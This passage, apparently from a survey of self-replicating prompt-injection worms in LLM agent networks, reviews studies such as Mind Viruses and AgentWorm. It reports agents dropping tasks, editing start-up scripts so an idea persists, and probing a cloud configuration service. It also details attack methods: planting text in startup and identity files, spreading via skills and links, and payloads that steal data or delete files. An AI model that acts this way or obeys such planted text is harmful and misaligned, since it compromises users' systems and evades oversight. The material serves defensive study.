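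Access controls may not reveal the problem either. Zha and Wang note that writing to a file and reading from it are both authorised operations, and that a control which checks each operation separately cannot detect the harmful sequence. A monitor would have to inspect the content to detect Morris II, as the Virtual Donkey does.

### An example with three assistants

Suppose a firm has two assistants, A and B, that use the same model service, M, but have separate mail stores, *S*ᴀ and *S*ʙ. A supplier's assistant, C, uses a model from another provider, N. A sends mail to B, and B shares a document, *D*, with C. Each assistant could still work if the other two stopped.

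The dependency graph has these arrows:

- A → M and A → *S*ᴀ
- B → M and B → *S*ʙ
- C → N

To estimate the harm from a failure of A, an engineer looks for services with a path to A. There are none, so *R*(A) = {A}. A and B both have a path to M, so *R*(M) = {M, A, B}. Both results are correct for outages, because B and C keep running if A stops, and neither A nor B can write anything if M stops.

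The data-flow graph contains this chain:

A → *S*ʙ → B → *D* → C

A's message arrives in B's mail store. B retrieves it and writes a document under its influence, and C reads the document. So *W*(A) = {A, *S*ʙ, B, *D*, C}. If A's mail store also keeps copies of the messages A sends, *S*ᴀ belongs in the set too.

| Event | Assistants in the dependency estimate | Assistants the event can affect |
|---|---|---|
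| A stops working | A | A |
| M stops working | A and B | A and B |
| A worm starts in A | A | A, B and C |

The dependency estimate for A misses B and C. The graph connects A and B because both need M, but that connection is unrelated to the worm's route. If B switched to provider N, *R*(M) would shrink to {M, A}, yet the worm could still reach B by mail. If A instead stopped writing to B, the worm could no longer reach B by this route, and *R*(M) would not change.

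An outage of M also differs from a worm. During the outage, neither A nor B can read or copy the worm's text, so the worm pauses in both assistants. The infected email is still in *S*ʙ when M recovers.

A and B both send text to M and receive text back. If the engineer drew M as a single point in the data-flow graph, a path would run from A through M to B, although M normally keeps the two assistants' requests apart. It is safer to draw each request as a separate point, or to count M as part of the assistant that calls it. If M did keep text from one request and show it in another, the path would be real. An engineer should likewise divide a shared mail server into mailboxes.

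Service failures and worm infections spread differently, so a change that reduces one can increase the other. In Krasnovsky and Zorkin's experiment, spare copies of services raised the resilience score. A spare copy of *S*ʙ would likewise protect B from losing its mail, but it would also preserve the infected email.

The difference can appear even on a single graph. *Scale-free topology of e-mail networks* studies a network in which a few people exchange mail with very many others. Such a network holds up well when random people stop answering, because most of them have few contacts. But the same structure makes it easier for an email virus to spread and persist.

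Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, calculate when the two aims conflict, using false claims that agents pass on by mistake. In their model, each agent combines its own answer with those of its neighbours and takes a majority vote. With 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time, an agent needs 16 neighbours to reach 90% accuracy. More neighbours also mean more chances to pass on an error. If every agent has *k* neighbours, the error's early growth factor is

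*R*ₑᵣᵣ = *q* × *τ* × *k*,

where *q* is how readily an exposed agent adopts the false claim and *τ* is the exposure per connection. The error tends to multiply when the factor is above 1. In their example *τ* is 0.12. If *q* is 1/3, 16 neighbours give a factor of 0.64, so a network can be both accurate and safe. If *q* is 2/3, the factor is 1.28, and no network in the model meets both requirements.

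The conflict depends on how much agents communicate. If each agent divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, extra connections don't change the growth factor. In a small test with six copies of Grok 4.3, Niu and colleagues increased each agent's neighbours from two to four to five, and the average number of agents that a false claim infected directly rose from 0.67 to 1.33 to 1.67. The share of exposed agents that adopted the claim stayed at one-third. The test had no attacker, so these figures are not estimates for a worm.

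### Failures that already travel with data

Reliability engineers might object that none of this is new to them. They already deal with failures that travel in data:

- **A request that crashes servers.** A malformed request crashes the server that handles it. If the sender tries again, it may crash the next server too.
- **A bad configuration push.** A faulty setting goes out to many machines at once, and all of them start to misbehave.
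- **Replicated corruption.** A database damages a record and then faithfully copies the damage to its replicas.

The internet's address system is an example from before language models. Domain name servers translate names into network addresses and cache the answers for reuse. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* describes how corrupted cache entries spread from server to server, a process that an earlier paper called a "natural computer virus".

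The objection is right, and it shows that the argument concerns data flows in general. The three failures differ in how much a dependency graph can reveal about them. A request that crashes a server moves from the caller to the server, while an outage spreads the other way. The graph shows which services will suffer once the server is down, but not that one request could bring down every copy of it. Replicated corruption moves with a write, from the original database to the copies, and the graph can miss that direction too. A bad configuration usually moves with a read, so if engineers have recorded the configuration store as a dependency, *R* of the store will include every service that could receive the bad setting.

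Not all existing precautions work against worms, though. The first two failures often cause crashes, which monitoring can detect. Replicated corruption may be silent, but the database sends the damaged record only to replicas that engineers have set up. An infected assistant, by contrast, can spread the text through anything it writes for someone else. An engineer can limit the effects of a customer's crashing request by confining that customer to one cell, but customers in different cells may still email each other, and a worm can spread through those emails.

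### Richer graphs and older security diagrams

A second objection is that engineers can add the missing arrows. A graph that also records what reads and writes each store will show that A writes to *S*ʙ and B reads from it. Several recent proposals for agents do something similar.

*GRADE* (2026) represents an agent's run as a graph that engineers can use to predict failures and locate their causes. With extra instrumentation, it can log what the agent reads from and writes to files, databases and tools. *GRADE* warns that these logs may contain sensitive material from the task, so a company that keeps them has to protect them too. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) combines several kinds of arrow in one graph, including structural dependencies and propagation between agents. An auditor can follow the arrows back from a harmful action to the untrusted input that caused it.

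*AgentFlow* (2026) analyses an agent program's source code and keeps component dependencies, the order of operations and data flows in separate graphs. Its two example applications use different graphs. The first uses the component dependencies to list the prompts, models, tools and memories that belong to an agent. The second combines the data flows with the order of operations to find out whether text from a prompt could reach a sensitive tool's input, following the data through as many agents as necessary.

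These proposals answer the objection about missing arrows by adding data flows. Whether the result is still called a dependency graph is a matter of naming. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and authorisation in agents, comes closest to disputing the argument here, since it places an action's blast radius "within the dependency graph". But it also allows several ways to calculate the radius, including through network connections and data flows. That is compatible with the argument, which concerns only graphs whose arrows mean that one service needs another.

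A third objection is that security teams have drawn suitable diagrams for decades. A data-flow diagram shows a system's processes, stores and outside parties, and the data that moves between them. An attack graph shows how an intruder could combine several steps to reach a target. Security specialists already think about agents this way. Lynch (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, classifies AI applications partly by how far engineers can trace their data flows in advance. Engineers know the whole flow of a simple chain of model calls beforehand, and they can trace every possible flow through a branching chain, although the path varies from run to run.

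This objection is also sound, and the argument gives such teams little reason to abandon their methods, though they may need to extend them in two ways. First, an attack graph built only from software flaws and stolen passwords has no step for an agent that obeys instructions in a document it was allowed to read. Second, an analysis of a single agent may stop too early. Lecture slides from UT Austin describe each attack as an untrusted source, such as an email, paired with a dangerous sink, such as a network connection through which the agent can reveal data. With a worm, the email that one agent sends is also the next agent's untrusted source, so the analyst has to repeat the analysis for each recipient.

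A company can get many of the arrows for email from records it already has. *Analyzing and Modeling Real-World Phenomena with Complex Networks* (2007) describes two ways to build an email graph. One uses server logs and draws an arrow from each sender to each recipient. The other uses address books and draws an arrow from each person to everyone in their address book. The server-log graph fits Morris II better, since that worm travels in ordinary correspondence, while the address-book graph suits older email worms that sent themselves to every address they could find.

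### Predicted and measured spread

No published study appears to have drawn both graphs for one system, released a worm in it and checked which prediction was closer. The case against the dependency graph is therefore inferred from what the arrows mean. *AgentWorm* (2026) predicts spread across a whole network, but it calculates this from success rates measured in smaller tests and has no outbreak of that size to compare with the result. For example, it projects that if operators cleaned 5% of infected agents in each cycle, infections would level off at about 95% of agents even with the most resistant model it tested.

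The main experiment in *Share-Borne AI Virus* used 36 simulated groups with an average of 7.6 assistants. No assistant called another, so if the first assistant were taken over, an estimate based on the dependency graph would include only that assistant. An estimate based on the data-flow graph would include every assistant in the group, because the sequence of tasks gave the text a possible route from the planted file to all of them.

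Compared with the measured spread, the dependency estimate was too small for both models, and the data-flow estimate was nearly right for DeepSeek-V4-Pro but far too large for GPT-5.6 Luna. On average, the attacker's goal entered the memory of 38% of assistants running GPT-5.6 Luna, or about three per group, and 98% of those running DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Smaller shares, 32% and 71% respectively, also kept enough of the instructions to pass the attack on.

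Most of the shortfall came from assistants that never read the attack text. When a clean assistant read a file, the file carried the attack 18% to 55% of the time, depending on the model. Assistants that read an infected file adopted the attack's goal in 69% to 100% of cases. Infected assistants often wrote files without the attack text, so a path on the graph did not always carry the attack.

Across the four models, measures of network shape such as group size and the number of sharing partners had almost no correlation with the share of assistants infected (between −0.05 and 0.07). But all the networks were connected random graphs of similar density, and every assistant was reachable in all of them. The experiment could therefore measure how far reachability overstates the spread, but not how well it separates exposed assistants from safe ones.

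In the main experiment, the attack also used an outside server. Infected assistants sent the files they wrote to the attacker's server, which inserted a fresh copy of the text. In a separate test on DeepSeek-V4-Flash without the server, the attack fully infected 21% of assistants. Without a server, the attack's spread would probably fall further below the data-flow estimate, though the two tests used different models.

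Following service dependencies backwards therefore remains useful for estimating the effects of outages, but it fails for worms. Following data flows forwards gives an upper limit on how many agents a worm can infect, provided that the graph includes every flow and the engineer follows the flows in chronological order. This limit is a poor forecast of how many agents the worm will actually infect, because that also depends on the probability of infection along each arrow. A complete graph is hard to build when data crosses company borders. In the example, the firm could tell from its own records that a worm in A might reach B, and that B had shared a document with the supplier. Only the supplier could say whether C read the document and where C's messages went next.

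## Experiments with simulated teams of agents

In the email experiments, the worm spread through ordinary correspondence. In a team of agents that share a task, its spread depends on which agents the designer allows to read outside content and each other's messages. Often only one or two agents open web pages or incoming documents, while others can access the database or run code. Researchers have used simulated teams to test whether planted text can spread from the first agent that reads it to the others.

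### From the agent that reads documents to those that don't

Lee and Tiwari (2024) gave an early demonstration, which they named Prompt Infection. Their data-theft scenario works roughly like this:

1. A user asks the team to process a document, and the reading agent opens it.
2. The document contains the attacker's text. The reading agent follows it and includes a copy in its message to the next agent.
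3. The next agent, which manages a database, receives the text from a teammate rather than from a stranger's document. It adds private records and passes everything on.
4. An agent that can run code sends the records to the attacker.

No agent could have carried out this theft alone, because the reading agent had no records and the database agent could not send them out. The text gives each agent the part of the job that suits its tools.

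Lee and Tiwari tested teams in which every agent sees the whole conversation and teams in which an agent sees only what earlier agents pass to it. The self-replicating attack worked in both, and in most of their tests it did better than an ordinary injection, which has a payload but no instruction to copy itself. When each agent sees only the previous agent's output, the attacker's text stops at the first agent unless that agent repeats it, whereas agents that can all read the full conversation may see the text anyway.

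Lee and Tiwari compared two OpenAI models and found that once the injected text had compromised GPT-4o, the more capable one, it was better than GPT-3.5 at carrying out the attacker's instructions, so its greater capability did not simply make it safer. Both models are now old, so these results are mainly of historical interest. Lee and Tiwari also tested the attack in simulated towns of 10 to 50 agents, where it spread between residents through conversations whose order was not set in advance.

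In a fixed pipeline like the data-theft team, a service dependency graph could have predicted the injection's route, because each agent needs the previous one's output to work.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) reports a newer test of 14 kinds of attack on a six-agent system built to resemble production software. Before any defences were added, 31.2% of injections succeeded. This rate combines quite different attacks, so it cannot be used to estimate the chance that a copied text passes from one agent to the next.

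### A coding team with one infected member

In *Mind Viruses* (August 2026), Papadopoulos, Shah, Zimmerman and Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic and its fellows programme, measured spread between agents more directly. They define a mind virus as an idea or goal that spreads because the agents that adopt it pass it on. In worms like Morris II, they write, the software's memory does the copying and no agent has to be persuaded. This slightly overstates the contrast, since Morris II also needed the model to write the text into each reply. But their infected agents do behave differently, arguing for the idea over several messages, often in their own words, and the other agent can ask questions or refuse.

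The first experiment used a team of six coding agents. They shared a workspace, took tasks from a common queue and could send each other private messages. Each ran for 30 turns. The researchers infected one agent by writing the idea into its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They left this agent only the messaging tool so that it could not write the idea directly into the shared files.

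The experiment starts after a takeover has already succeeded, so it involves no prompt injection. The infected agent has the idea in the place where models are trained to look for instructions. The results cover only the later hops, and a company can't use them to estimate how likely an outside document is to infect the first agent.

The messages were also far from typical. An open model, Kimi K2.5, rewrote the infected agent's instructions over about nine generations, keeping the versions that had spread best in trials. Papadopoulos and colleagues chose it because Claude models refused the task. They tested two kinds of idea that they treat as benign, advocacy for whales and for the welfare of AI systems, and two that they treat as harmful, the supremacy of one country and of AI over humans.

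The researchers determined which agents were infected by checking the private memory file each agent kept. At the end of a run, they warned each agent that its working context was about to disappear and gave it one more turn to write down what mattered. Another model then scored the file from 0 to 3, and only a 3 counted as an infection.

This test is strict about belief but measures spread less well. Under the scoring rules for whale advocacy, an agent that only retells the story and passes it on gets a 1, while an agent must produce its own arguments or projects to get a 3. An agent could therefore relay the idea to the whole team and still count as uninfected. A worm spreads when agents relay it, so the published rates may miss some of the agents that would spread one.

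### Which ideas the team adopted

The benign ideas spread to some extent in all the models the researchers compared. The spread of the harmful ideas depended much more on the model. Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 32B were susceptible to the idea of AI supremacy, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. DeepSeek V3.2 seemed to resist the idea of AI welfare, mainly because it failed to write anything to its memory file. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute this failure to limited ability rather than resistance.

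In one run with Claude Haiku 4.5, the infected agent asked its teammates what whales meant to them. Several took up the subject, and one that had started clean began sending other clean agents specifications for decoding sperm whale calls. The team eventually wrote translation code and planned to contact whale researchers, though it had no means of contacting them.

In a more worrying run with Gemini 3 Flash, agents dropped their tasks, wrote manifestos into files and changed a start-up script so that the message would return. One also tried to write to the cloud provider's internal configuration service. Such network commands appeared in only 1 of 20 trials, but attempts to make the idea persist were much more common. Agents also often discussed converting or "purging" teammates that had not joined, sometimes when neither agent had been infected at the start.

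### Who can message whom

Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the coding team in two layouts. In the first, the infected agent could message all five others. In the second, it could message only one, and that agent could message the other four. Adoption fell sharply in the second layout, mostly because the agent in the middle failed to convince the rest, although it succeeded in some trials.

In both layouts, a path leads from the infected agent to every other agent, so a data-flow graph gives the same reachable set. A dependency graph would give an estimate of one agent for both, because each coding agent takes its own tasks from the queue and could carry on without the others. The experiment supports both halves of the earlier argument, because the idea reached agents that did not depend on the infected one, and the number it reached was well below the upper limit when it needed a second hop.

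A made-up example shows how strongly a second hop can matter. Suppose the first agent convinces half of those it messages, and an agent it has convinced manages only one in ten. If the first agent can message all five teammates, it infects 2.5 of them on average, even if none of them passes the idea on. If it can message only one, the average is

0.5 + (0.5 × 4 × 0.1) = 0.7.

With a success rate of one half at both hops, the second layout would still give only 1.5.

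The comparison probably overstates how well this layout protects a team. Papadopoulos and colleagues developed the messages in the first layout, where a message could succeed without making a second hop. An attacker who expected an agent in the middle could develop a message for that layout. The clean agents could also leave text for each other in the shared workspace, so the messaging layout did not include every data flow between them.

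Other simulations suggest that more connections can sometimes slow the spread. In *Corrupting Ties* (2026), researchers planted a bias in one agent and measured how far the other agents' decisions diverged as a result. Dense networks limited the bias. In a star-shaped network, where the outer agents communicate through a central one, planting the bias in the central agent produced a divergence of about 27% among the outer agents and 22% in the central agent's own later decisions. Planting it in an outer agent had far less influence.

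An agent's position in a chain also mattered, though less predictably. When the researchers biased the first agent, the second agent's decisions diverged by about 25%, but when they biased the second, the third agent's diverged by 32%, even though each came directly after the biased agent. Closing the chain into a loop reduced the divergence of the final decision.

The two papers probably differ because their agents use the messages they read differently. When an agent weighs several opinions, one biased teammate influences it less if it also reads messages from four clean ones. But a worm only needs an agent to read and obey its instruction once, so each additional agent that reads an infected agent's messages gives the worm another chance to spread. Clean messages may still help by distracting the agent, but they don't override the attacker's instruction by outnumbering it.

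The advantage of a central position seems to hold more generally. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* (2026) found that false content spread faster and further through networks of language models when it started from central agents, while content from the edge often stayed there. The infected agent in the second layout of *Mind Viruses* was at the edge, and an outward-facing agent whose output many others read would be a much better starting point for an attacker.

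### A chain of agents that forget

The coding team could talk throughout the experiment, so the first agent had many chances to repeat itself. Papadopoulos and colleagues built a second experiment, the virus chain, to test whether an idea could survive many hops when the first agent could not keep repeating it.

Here each agent has its own isolated computer and works in short sessions. Its conversation disappears after each session, and only its files remain. Each agent starts with two files, a memory file and an identity file that describes its character and aims. The software places the identity file in the system prompt at the start of each session, as does OpenClaw, a popular program for running autonomous agents.

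At each hop, an infected agent meets a clean one, and each has ten turns to act or exchange messages. A model then judges whether the clean agent's files now contain the idea and would probably lead it to spread the idea in its next session. If so, the newly infected agent loses its context and meets new agents. The researchers fix the number of meetings per hop at *N* and divide them evenly among the agents infected in the previous hop, because a successful idea would otherwise soon require too many simulations to manage.

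The share of the *N* meetings that end in infection is an estimate of the transmission probability, *p*. If each infected agent meets *c* clean ones before someone cleans it, its reproduction number is

*R* = *p* × *c*,

so an outbreak tends to grow when *c* is greater than 1/*p*. The chain measures *p*. The researchers chose how many meetings took place, so the experiment cannot supply a realistic value for *c*.

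### Ideas that changed on the way

The messages from the coding team did poorly in this setting. The AI supremacy and German supremacy messages failed to infect even the first new agent, and the whale messages lasted only a few hops. Three others got through ten hops, but in a weakened form. When the researchers asked the later agents questions that should reveal the ideology, they found little of it.

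Messages developed specially for the chain did better, though many of them also drifted. One cause was paraphrase, as in a game of telephone. A message about American dominance argued that agents exist thanks to American technology. Some hops later, it had become a notice that agents relied on standard processors and the Linux operating system. A message about AI rights stopped mentioning rights and became a request to treat the next mind as real and ask it to do the same. The other cause was the default identity file, whose advice to be helpful and resourceful blended with the new idea.

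The infection rate did not fall as the ideology faded. An idea can therefore keep spreading after its payload has stopped working, so a defender who looks only for harmful behaviour would miss agents that are still spreading the idea.

Repeated rewriting produced a mind virus that asks agents to copy it word for word, which keeps the text intact. This version works much like Morris II, except that it persuades the agent to accept and copy the text.

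### Where the agent stores the text

Papadopoulos and colleagues also developed four messages, each designed to make an agent take a specific action. The first has the agent save a file advertising a cryptocurrency, the second has it secretly add a label to files that programmers commit to a project, the third has it delete files from a user's home directory, and the fourth has it run an installation script from an unknown source. All four spread through chains of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents and chains of Gemini 3 Flash agents. Infection rates dropped slightly at the second hop, then stayed roughly constant.

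How often an infected agent went on to infect the next one depended on where it had stored the text.

| Where the infected agent kept the text | Infected the next agent | Did not try, or failed to pass the text on properly | The next agent refused or did not take it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity file, written by the researchers (first agent) | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Identity file, written during an earlier hop | 55% | 23% | 22% |
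| Another file in the workspace | 17% | 68% | 14% |

The 55% and 17% figures are therefore rates of onward infection, not measures of how easily an attacker can get text into each type of file. Among agents infected during the experiment, 88% had the text in the identity file and 12% elsewhere.

Most of the gap between text in an identity file and text in another file arose before the next agent had a chance to refuse it, because agents usually overlooked or dismissed the other file when they started up. The difference was smaller once an agent tried to pass the text on. These attempts succeeded about 71% of the time (55 out of 77) when the text was in the sender's identity file and about 55% of the time (17 out of 31) when it was in another file.

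An engineer could apply this directly to a data-flow graph. Both files hold the same text and have an arrow to the agent, but the software shows the agent its identity file in every session, while the agent has to find the other file itself. By the formula above, an agent that carries the text in its identity file has to meet about two others to pass the text to one of them on average, compared with about six if it carries the text elsewhere.

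### Models, tasks and the appearance of harm

Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped the action messages completely. Even when the researchers put the text in its own identity file, it removed the text and warned the other agent. Gemini 3.1 Pro also resisted strongly, though less so when its identity file was empty. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Both had been immune to the AI supremacy message in the coding team, so resistance to one harmful message doesn't reliably predict resistance to another.

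Claude Haiku 4.5 never spread a harmful ideology in the chain, but it would pass on a message that deleted people's files when the wording presented the deletion as tidying up. The models apparently responded to how harmful a request looked, and an action with an innocent explanation looked less harmful than an open call for domination. Some agents accepted the text that told them to run a script, but inspected the script first and didn't run it. A message designed to steal passwords and keys failed on Claude Haiku 4.5 despite several attempts, but had some success on Gemini 3 Flash.

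Infection and spread also depended on an agent's task and identity file. Agents with no task or an empty identity file were the easiest to infect. Agents with coding tasks spread the text less, mostly because an infected agent resumed its unfinished work when it next ran and did not return to the message. Giving an agent a ready-made character did not protect it in this way, and one playing a pirate accepted the installation script while staying in character. A short warning in the identity file stopped the action messages completely.

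### Twenty hops and natural selection

In a longer test, Papadopoulos and colleagues ran the four action messages for 20 hops, with 20 meetings per hop. They deleted everything except the identity file after each hop. All four messages were still spreading at the end.

This result is weaker than it may seem, because the experiment discards failures and starts each hop from the previous hop's successes. If each meeting independently has a 55% chance of infection, the chance that all 20 meetings at a hop fail is less than one in eight million. But a single chain with one meeting per hop would complete 20 hops only about once in 156,000 attempts. The Morris II chains were single chains, and most lasted much longer than that, since Cohen and colleagues put the worm directly into the model's input and had no second agent that might resist it. The two sets of chains therefore should not be compared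 hop by hop.

The long runs provide evidence that a text can become more infectious as it spreads. Some agents altered the message before saving it, and for two of the four messages the changes built up. When the researchers tested each surviving version in 50 new meetings, some infected more agents than the original had. One change softened the wording, and another credited the text to a particular agent, which made it look more trustworthy. A defender who has the original text might therefore fail to recognise the versions that infect the most agents.

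### A bias without a message

The text may not even need to mention what it spreads. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) used subliminal prompting, which biases a model towards a concept through words or word fragments that have no evident connection to it. They prompted one agent this way in a network of six, which they tested in two layouts. The bias weakened as it spread, but every part of the network still favoured the concept more than usual. Prompting one agent may also have made others less truthful on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods.

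No agent receives an instruction to copy anything, so this is not a prompt injection worm. The bias still travels along data flows, because the other agents can pick it up only from what they read. A detector like the Virtual Donkey would have no copied text to match. However, the bias weakens as it spreads, and six agents are too few to show whether it would last in a large network, whereas copied text can arrive at full strength. The version of the paper listed for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Thought Virus: Spreading Subliminal Biases in Multi-Agent Systems*, drops the phrase "viral misalignment" from its title, and the new wording fits the evidence better.

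### Moving the chain to a social network

Simulations let researchers run experiments that would be reckless outside a simulation, such as releasing a file-deleting worm, and change one condition at a time. But the conditions they hold fixed can determine the result. In the virus chain, agents usually started with no task, were connected to one other agent and had ten turns to talk. They could also rewrite part of their own system prompt, which many real agents can't.

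Papadopoulos and colleagues tested how much this mattered by building a private copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Six agents filled it with posts. A clean agent then logged in and found the attacker's message in the latest post. If the agent saved the message in its files, the researchers erased its context, moved the site forward by two hours and watched what the agent posted.

After many rounds of rewriting, the researchers had not found a message that infected an agent at the second hop. Even a harmless message failed, as did messages aimed at agents with empty identity files. Agents trusted a post less than a direct message, and other posts competed for their attention. When an infected agent wrote something, it mixed the instructions with philosophical themes it had read elsewhere on the site, and the result no longer convinced other agents. The Moltbook replica was small,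 and the agents may have recognised the same few names when they returned, so a larger network might behave differently. The researchers also searched real Moltbook posts and found no clear spread from agent to agent.

The researchers came closest with a hybrid that used ordinary code to do the copying. A post persuaded the agent to run an installation script, which overwrote the agent's identity file. This worked over one hop about 60% of the time with Gemini 3 Flash and about 5% with GPT-5.4, but not with Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers did not test further hops. A map of which messages an agent can read would show how the post reached the agent, but to cover the whole route it would also need to include the script's permission to write to the identity file.

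Whether a worm is useful to an attacker also depends on the system. In the coding team, all six agents worked on the same machine, so anyone who controlled one could probably reach everything without infecting the others. On a social network, it may be easier to flood the site with posts than to get agents to repeat one. Papadopoulos and colleagues expect worms to be more useful inside companies, where the agent with the right permissions may be several hops from any agent that an outsider can reach.

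## Tests on working agent software and office products

The simulated teams ran in settings that researchers had built for the purpose. Programs that people install have their own startup files, schedules and message channels, which determine where a worm can persist and which agent reads it next. During 2026, researchers tested self-copying text on open-source agent frameworks and on Microsoft's Copilot for Word, and OpenAI found such text in simulated versions of email, file storage and Slack. In some of these tests, researchers followed a worm through several agents, while in others they saw a single agent copy the text and inferred that it would spread further.

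### A worm in OpenClaw's startup files

In March 2026, researchers at Peking University and four other institutions published *AgentWorm*, which tests a worm on OpenClaw, an agent that people run on their own machines and connect to messaging services such as Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp. It can run commands, control a browser and manage files. According to OpenClaw's own usage data, more than 40,000 copies were active in April 2026.

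Each copy of the software has several text files that define how the agent should behave. One describes its personality, and another contains its working rules, including what to do when a session starts. The software puts these files in the system prompt at the start of every session without checking who wrote them. The agent can also edit them. If a message leads it to add a paragraph to its rules, that paragraph will be among its instructions when the next session starts.

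An infection has four steps:

1. The attacker, or an agent that already carries the worm, posts in a channel that the target agent reads.
2. The target agent follows the post and adds the worm to its working rules in two places. One entry runs the payload, and the other makes the agent pass the worm on.
3. When the next session starts, the software loads the rules and the agent carries out the payload.
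4. The agent then passes the worm on during its ordinary activity in shared channels, where other agents can read it.

The worm therefore stays in the startup file until the agent reads it. Data flows from a shared channel into that file, then into the agent's input, and from the agent back to a channel.

The researchers tried three payloads. One collected information about the agent's machine, one wasted computing power and paid model use, and one fetched further commands from an attacker-controlled web address. The third is the most flexible because the attacker can change what infected agents do without infecting them again.

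*AgentWorm* presents this design as an advance on earlier worms such as Morris II, which it describes as limited to a single hop and lost once the retrieved text changes. This description is unfair to Morris II, since Cohen and colleagues ran it through chains of 20 hops and its text stays in the mailbox. The more important difference is that Morris II could only change what an assistant wrote in an email, whereas an OpenClaw agent that has rewritten its own rules may use any tool its owner has given it.

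### Links, skills and chat messages

The worm can reach the next agent by three routes. An infected agent can post a link to the attacker's web page, from which the new agent copies the worm's text. It can also recommend a skill (an add-on package) that the attacker has uploaded to ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace. The skill's setup instructions then put the text into the startup file. ClawHub automatically scans skills for malware but doesn't require human review. Finally, the infected agent can send the whole text in a chat message and ask the new agent to adopt it.

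*AgentWorm* combined these three routes with the three payloads on five language models, and the attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials. Skills worked best, at 82%. Links and chat messages together averaged just over half, assuming each route had the same number of trials. Results differed sharply between models, and some models blocked the stored payload even after it had reached the startup file. The skill route got past the safeguards of all five models, perhaps because installing a skill normally involves following its setup instructions.

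Links and skills also avoid the copying errors that weakened many of the messages in the virus chain, because the infected agent only has to pass on an address or a name, and each new agent gets a fresh copy of the text from the attacker. With chat messages, the model has to write out the text itself. The worm includes a check that the new agent's copy is exact, but most of the losses over several hops still came from changes in the wording of messages. Relying on a hosted copy also has a drawback for the attacker. If ClawHub removed the skill, agents could no longer infect others by recommending it, although those already infected would keep the text in their startup files.

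The longest chains reached five hops. If each hop had a 63% chance of success, a chain would get that far in about one in ten attempts, and at 82%, in more than one in three. These estimates are rough because the 63% is an average over models that behaved very differently. A chain might pass easily through several agents running a susceptible model and stop at the first one running a resistant model.

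The 63% success rate probably also overstates what an infected agent could achieve with a single post on a public forum. The paper's summary describes an infection that begins with a single message, but in the published procedure the infected agent can try several times and send persuasive follow-ups if the target does not comply. OpenClaw agents use Moltbook as well as group chats, and the mind viruses never made a second hop on the private copy of that site.

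The tests used an unmodified release of OpenClaw, with its default settings, on isolated private networks. OpenClaw's sandbox stops the worm completely, but owners have to turn it on. The default settings were a realistic choice because *AgentWorm* found no public configuration that had enabled the controls needed to break the cycle. After the researchers adapted its text, the worm infected agents on Hermes Agent at similar rates, even though that framework has different developers and additional protections. This suggests that the weakness comes from a common design, in which an agent can edit files that the software later loads as instructions, rather than from a mistake specific to OpenClaw.

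### Files that agents reload on a schedule

If an agent restarts only once a month, its startup file is rarely read. Many agent programs also check for pending work at regular intervals. They load a file of tasks into the model's input and let the model decide what to do. The worm that Zha and Wang (May 2026) tested on three open-source frameworks is stored in these task files.

The attacker puts text in a channel or document that the agent processes, and the agent writes some version of it into its task file. At the next scheduled check, the software includes the file in the model's input. If the agent is set up to report its work to a shared channel, or to the person or agent it last contacted, the report can include the worm's text. Another agent reads it, writes it into its own task file and repeats the cycle. As with Morris II, the worm spreads through the agent's normal communication,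 and its text doesn't need to specify the next victim.

Because of the schedule, no one has to open a file or ask a question after the first step. The schedule also affects how fast the worm can spread. An agent that checks its task file every half hour can trigger the worm 48 times a day, whereas an infected email in Maria's mailbox stays inactive until she writes about a related subject.

Zha and Wang explain that this design can be reasonable for a personal assistant. If only the owner can write to the agent, it can treat every message as an order and save it for later. But owners also add their assistants to group chats, where the agents see text from strangers and from other people's agents. Even if the software is unchanged, the data-flow graph now has an arrow from every member of the group to the agent's task file.

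To find the files that could carry a worm, Zha and Wang built a program that analyses a framework's source code. It follows data from each place where the software reads a file to each place where the software builds the model's input. The program found 31 possible carriers in the three frameworks:

| Framework | Carriers loaded into the system prompt | Carriers loaded into the user prompt | Total |
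|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| B | 2 | 10 | 12 |
| C | 1 | 7 | 8 |

A list of the services each agent calls would have revealed few of these routes, because an agent that reads its own task file is not calling another agent. However, the program covers only the part of the route inside an agent. The framework's source code cannot show which other agents read the channel, because that depends on how people have set it up.

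The team also used language models to develop text that would survive being summarised. One model proposed a text, another rewrote it as an agent might when shortening a conversation, and a judge checked whether the result would still persist, spread and carry out the payload. *AgentWorm* tries to keep the wording intact, whereas this method tries to preserve the text's effect even when the wording changes.

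Some agents in the tests could only handle files and send messages, while others could run any code. Zha and Wang report that a worm could use an agent's greater permissions by sending it a request through another agent. The receiving agent trusted the request because it came from a fellow agent, a pattern Lee and Tiwari had already shown in a simulated team. The worm also took data out of the agents' workspaces.

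### Which files agents obey

Zha and Wang found that agents obeyed planted text more often when the file containing it was loaded into the user prompt, which normally holds the user's current requests, than when it was loaded into the system prompt. They think this is because models treat the user prompt as a direct command and the system prompt as background. Of the 31 carriers they found, 26 were loaded into the user prompt.

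This seems to conflict with the other tests. *AgentWorm* places its text in the system prompt, which it treats as the position with the most authority. In the virus chain, agents that kept the text in their identity file, which is also part of the system prompt, infected the next agent about three times as often as agents that kept it elsewhere.

The results from the virus chain are easy to reconcile with Zha and Wang's, because the agents in the virus chain had to find the other files themselves, while Zha and Wang looked at files that the software puts in front of the model, many of them at the start of a session or on a schedule. Whether the model sees a file at all could therefore matter more than where the text appears in the prompt. *AgentWorm* shows that text in the system prompt can work well but does not show that text in the user prompt would work less well. Zha and Wang describe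 compliance only as "high" for the user prompt and "lower" for the system prompt, so the size of the difference is unclear. Engineers building a data-flow graph should mark files that load automatically as high-risk, whether they load into the system prompt or the user prompt.

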